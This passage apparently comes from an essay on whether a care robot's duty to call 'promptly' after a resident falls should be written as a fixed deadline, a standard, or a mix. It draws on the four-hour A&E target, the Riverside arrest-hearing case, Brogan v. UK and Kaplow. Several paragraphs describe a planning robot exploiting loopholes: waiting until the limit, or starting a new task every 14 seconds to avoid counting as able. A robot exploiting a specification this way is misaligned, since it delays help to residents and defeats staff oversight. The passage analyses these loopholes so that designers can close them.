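A fine that grew with the delay might have avoided one defect of the target. A hospital paid the same for a patient who stayed 4 hours and 5 minutes as for one who stayed 12 hours, so the fine gave it no reason to hurry once the limit had passed. This matters more when many patients exceed the limit. Medical Xpress (2017) reports a debate that year about scrapping the target. The target's defenders said that it had undoubtedly reduced waits and was probably associated with fewer deaths, but also that the National Health Service as a whole had not met it since 2015. Galloway, in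 *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, a later newspaper commentary, accuses hospitals of gaming the figures and leaving the sickest patients at risk. A commentary is weak evidence for this, but the study's data can't be used to rebut it because they end in 2013, when hospitals were close to the 95% target.

### When does a limit make people wait?

The limit made staff hurry in the emergency departments, but it may have had the opposite effect in Riverside County. The county usually held arraignments on the last day possible for people arrested early in the week. The Supreme Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether the county had good reasons for this or was delaying without reason.

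The tightness of the limit probably explains some of the difference. Many hospital patients would have stayed longer than four hours without the target. In Riverside County, the district attorney acknowledged in a brief that officials could complete nearly 90% of cases in 24 hours or less, but the county allowed itself two days. People have to speed up to meet a limit shorter than their usual delay, but can slow down if the limit is longer. The care robot is like the county, since it can place a call in seconds but has four minutes to do so.

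If a log has many calls just before the limit, the robot was either hurrying to finish something first or had nothing to do and waited. The nursing home would have to check what the robot was doing during those minutes to tell which.

Justice Scalia, who dissented in the Riverside case, gave an example of the harm in letting police wait. Police in Charlottesville, Virginia, had arrested a student who refused to pay a restaurant's $5 fee for a lost tab. A magistrate refused to issue a warrant, and the student went free. Scalia wrote that under the majority's ruling, the police could lawfully have held him for up to 48 hours while they arranged an arraignment.

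People often have other reasons not to use all the time a limit allows. A nurse who finds a woman on the floor wants to help her. Gruber and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, which will always treat a patient with a life-threatening injury at once because they also care about keeping patients alive. A planning program has only the goals its designers gave it. If the specification contains the 4-minute limit and also rewards the robot for finishing the vacuuming, the robot will vacuum for as much of the 4 minutes as it can. Permission to wait is therefore a more serious fault in a norm for robots than in a norm for people.

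### One number for every case

The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to bring an arrested person "promptly" before a judge but sets no deadline. In 1984, the European Court of Human Rights said that promptness "must be assessed in each case according to its special features". A separate opinion in a later case, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, cites that judgment and adds that "promptly" cannot mean "immediately".

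The longest delay that a state could justify nevertheless came to define "promptly". In 1966 the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before they reached the Court, accepted delays of up to four days in a case against the Netherlands. A dissenting member later complained, in an opinion also on Lexploria, that people had since interpreted "promptly" as meaning within four days.

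*Brogan and Others v. the United Kingdom* concerned whether special circumstances could extend this period. Police had held four terrorism suspects without bringing them before a judge, for periods ranging from four days and 6 hours to six days and 16.5 hours. The Commission agreed that promptness might work differently in terrorism cases. According to an opinion on Lexploria, it accepted the two shorter periods, the longer of which was four days and 11 hours, and rejected the other two. In 1988 the Court found that even the shortest period was not prompt, according to Law and Pluralism's *Brogan and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a university summary of the judgment. According to a later case on Lexploria, the British government then lodged a derogation, a formal notice that suspends some of a state's obligations in an emergency.

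Because the Commission and the Court judged each case by its features, they could consider why the police needed more time, but they also reached opposite conclusions about two of the four prisoners. A nursing home that asked two head nurses to judge each call by its circumstances should expect them to disagree about some calls.

A norm can avoid using one number for every case without requiring a separate judgement for each. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act, as with a speed limit. The content of a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, is set afterwards, when a court judges what somebody did. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question. A speed limit is a rule whether it is the same everywhere or varies with the road, the weather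 and the vehicle.

On this analysis, a 4-minute limit for every fall ignores circumstances because it is simple, and a designer can correct that while still using rules by setting separate limits for different situations, as the dressing robot's rules do. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), a later encyclopedia entry, treats the choice between simple and detailed rules as a matter of information costs, since somebody has to formulate each distinction and everybody has to apply it. A robot can apply fifty distinctions as easily as two if its sensors can detect them, but its designers still have to think of all fifty and find evidence for each time limit.

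### Reasons for delay

In the arrest cases, whether an officer acted "promptly" seems to depend largely on the reasons for the delay. Scalia traced the requirement to English common law, under which an officer had to bring a prisoner before a magistrate "as soon as he reasonably can". The time needed to reach a magistrate justified a delay, but the wish to investigate further did not. Scalia argued that the old law determines which reasons are acceptable, while the number of hours they justify is a function "of helicopters and telephones".

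The fall norm can be divided in the same way. What the community demands determines whether physically supporting another resident, or finishing the vacuuming, excuses a delay. An engineer can measure how long it takes to settle a resident in a chair or get a telephone line. If "promptly" means "without needless delay", a designer would have to ask people which activities the robot may finish first, because asking how many seconds they would accept in general could not give the right τ.

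Scalia nevertheless wanted a number as well. He imagined that California had only one magistrate, so that each hearing took place a year after the arrest. Every prisoner would have had his hearing as soon as a magistrate was available, but nobody would call it prompt. "At some point, legitimate reasons for delay become illegitimate," he wrote. He argued that the state could always produce a reason for delay, because it controls how many magistrates it has, and that the guarantee would be worthless without an outer time limit. He thought the limit should be 24 hours.

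The same could happen in the nursing home. If the management gives one robot the work of three, the robot will almost always have a good reason for calling late. With a limit that applies whatever the reason, the home would have to explain every delay of more than 4 minutes, which would expose the problem and might eventually lead the home to buy a second robot.

Setting a maximum delay does not settle which reasons for delay are acceptable. Scalia and the majority agreed that completing the administrative steps and finding a magistrate justified some delay, but they disagreed about whether a county could also wait in order to combine two hearings. Choosing a different number of hours would not have resolved that disagreement.

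### What a stated number makes possible

The Supreme Court reluctantly set a specific limit because the vague standard "promptly" had led to a "flurry of systemic challenges" to local practices, with federal judges overseeing the operation of jails. A limit of 48 hours allowed counties to plan. *In the Wake of the McLaughlin Decision* (Rowe, 1991) describes a procedure that Santa Clara County, also in California, developed that year to comply with the ruling.

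Kaplow explains why a number guides conduct better than a standard such as "promptly". People are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. A standard leaves them to guess what a court will say later. It also moves the work of deciding from the lawmaker to the people who must comply and to the courts, which repeat it in every case. A nursing home where the robot finds somebody on the floor every week would therefore avoid much argument by settling the number once. For a very rare event, judging afterwards may take less work.

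A robot has to act before anybody judges the circumstances, so its designers must in any case give the word some content in advance.

A fixed deadline is also easier to check. The nursing home needs only the times of the discovery and the call, whereas checking for needless delay requires a record of what the robot was doing and what else it could have done. But a deadline still depends on when the clock starts. Under the GDPR, the 72 hours begin when an organisation becomes aware of the breach. That means having a reasonable degree of certainty, according to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines (reposted on Issuu). The care robot has the same problem if its camera shows something that may be a person or a heap of laundry. If the clock starts only when the robot is certain, it can spend several minutes checking without using any of its 4 minutes.

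Data protection law reduces the temptation to wait for certainty before reporting. The EDPB (2025), like OHRP in its advice on research incidents, accepts a short first notice within the 72 hours, which organisations complete as they investigate. According to the guidelines on Issuu, there is also no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, such as when an organisation reports a lost USB key and later finds it on its own premises. A nursing home could follow this by not counting false alarms against the robot, though the night staff might object if there were too many.

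People can also falsify times. Gruber and colleagues tested for this by checking the last digit of each recorded wait, since true waits should end in each digit about equally often. They concluded that hospitals had probably misrecorded fewer than 1% of waits. A robot's log is harder for staff to alter by hand, but the designers choose which event counts as the discovery.

One argument for fixed deadlines is that they treat everyone equally. Under Riverside County's policy, a prisoner's wait depended on the day of the week, because somebody arrested on a Thursday might not see a judge until Monday. The Supreme Court's 48-hour limit includes weekends, so it is the same whatever the day of arrest. A 4-minute limit would similarly protect a resident who falls on a Sunday night, when few staff are around to notice a delayed call for help. But equal limits don't guarantee equal care, because the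 same wait harms some residents more than others.

People can dispute a number more precisely than they can a word. Scalia wrote, "I do not know how the Court calculated its outer limit of 48 hours," and argued for 24. He noted that almost all the courts that had set a limit based on the time needed for arrest procedures had chosen 24 hours. Eight states explicitly required a hearing within that time, and only seven explicitly allowed longer. The majority replied that a 24-hour limit would force Riverside County and many others to speed up their procedures, presumably by hiring more police officers and magistrates.

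The same dispute shows how easily people can credit a number with a justification it never had. The trial court had ordered hearings within 36 hours without explaining the figure. The appeal court called 36 hours ample. The Supreme Court majority then wrote that the appeal court had found that processing a prisoner takes 36 hours. Scalia objected that it had made no such finding. Designers who copy a time limit from an earlier robot's rules can make the same mistake, so they should record who chose the number and why.

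### Four versions of the fall norm

The care robot's norm can take several forms, and three episodes are enough to tell them apart. In each episode, the robot finds the woman on the floor at 2:14:00.

- The idle robot has nothing else to do and calls after 10 seconds.
- The busy robot is supporting another resident, who would fall if it let go. It settles her in a chair after 290 seconds and calls 10 seconds later, after 300 seconds in all.
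- The waiting robot has nothing else to do, but it calls only after 239 seconds.

If "promptly" means "without needless delay", the idle robot and the busy robot have kept the norm, and the waiting robot has broken it.

The fixed bound is 4 minutes in every case. The context-specific version allows 4 minutes when the robot is free and 8 minutes when it is holding somebody. In the version with degrees, promptness falls evenly from 1 for an instant call to 0 for one made after 6 minutes. These numbers are only illustrative.

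The remaining version follows the Supreme Court's wording, "as soon as is reasonably feasible", with an outer limit. It can be written as two STL formulas:

G ¬G[0,15] (owed ∧ able)

G(fall → F[0,240] call)

Here *owed* is true from the moment the robot finds somebody until it calls, and *able* is true whenever the robot could call without dropping something that excuses a delay. The first formula means that *owed* and *able* are never both true for 15 seconds in a row. The second is the 4-minute limit. As in the Riverside case, a call after the limit requires a justification but is not automatically a breach.

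| Version of the norm | Idle robot, 10 seconds | Busy robot, 300 seconds | Waiting robot, 239 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound | kept | broken | kept |
| Context-specific bound | kept | kept | kept |
| Degree of promptness | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| As soon as feasible, with outer limit | kept | needs a justification, which the log supplies | broken |

The fixed bound gives the wrong result for two of the three robots. The robot that kept a resident from falling violates it, and the one that stood and waited meets it. All four complaints apply to the fixed bound, but its advantage is that anyone can check it with a clock.

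The context-specific bound no longer counts the busy robot as late, which answers the objection that a fixed deadline doesn't account for circumstances, at least for those the designers foresaw. It still sets a sharp cutoff in each context and still lets the robot wait for no reason. The busy robot could even have waited longer than the idle one, because its 8-minute limit would have left it another 3 minutes and 10 seconds after it had settled the other resident. The designer could switch back to the shorter limit once the robot's hands are free, but the robot could still spend that time doing nothing.

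Scoring promptness by degree removes the sharp cutoff between 3:59 and 4:01, since the two calls now differ by less than 0.01. It also removes permission to wait, because every second lowers the score and a robot that plans for the highest score will call at once if it can. But the busy robot scores 0.17 and the waiting robot 0.34, so a head nurse who ranked the month's calls by promptness would put the busy robot last, even though it was the careful one. If the home sets a minimum score, the sharp cutoff returns.

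"As soon as feasible" gives the intended verdict in all three episodes. It removes permission to wait, except for the 15 seconds, and takes account of the robot's reasons. It still has two sharp cutoffs, at 15 seconds and 4 minutes. The 15 seconds should be easier to justify than the 4 minutes were, because they only have to cover the time the robot needs to place a call, which engineers can measure. A call one second past the 4-minute cutoff leads to a question instead of a verdict.

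If the home treated 4 minutes as an absolute limit, as the words "in no event" suggest, the busy robot would have broken the norm. That judgment is defensible only if the robot could have called for help while holding the other resident, for instance with a voice-operated wall telephone.

Most of the difficulty now lies in the signal *able*. If the designers let vacuuming excuse a delay, the waiting robot only has to start vacuuming. If picking up any new task makes *able* false, a robot could start one every 14 seconds and never be at fault under the first formula. The designers therefore have to list the activities that excuse a delay and prevent the robot from choosing to start one while it still has to make a call, unless another resident is in danger. The list can depend on the woman's condition, so that the robot may finish pouring a drink if she only wants a hand up, but not if she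 is bleeding. The outer limit catches some of the cases that the list gets wrong, but it would not catch a robot that vacuums for 3 minutes under a careless definition of *able*.

The robot whose conduct is in question also records whether it was *able* to act. After a late call, the nursing home has only that record to show that the robot's hands were full, unless a camera or a nurse can confirm it. The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the government after 48 hours, and the government usually has the records. The home could likewise require the operator to show what the robot was doing, and treat a missing record as a breach.

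Designers can also combine versions by having promptness start to fall only when the robot becomes able to call. The idle robot and the busy robot then both score 0.97, since each called 10 seconds after it could, and the waiting robot still scores 0.34. If designers add the outer limit, a robot that is never able to call still triggers a review after 4 minutes. This version gives a planner a reason to hurry at every moment and changes abruptly only at the review. However, designers must supply a curve, a list of excuses and a limit instead of the single number a fixed bound needs, and residents and their families would have more trouble understanding it well enough to object.
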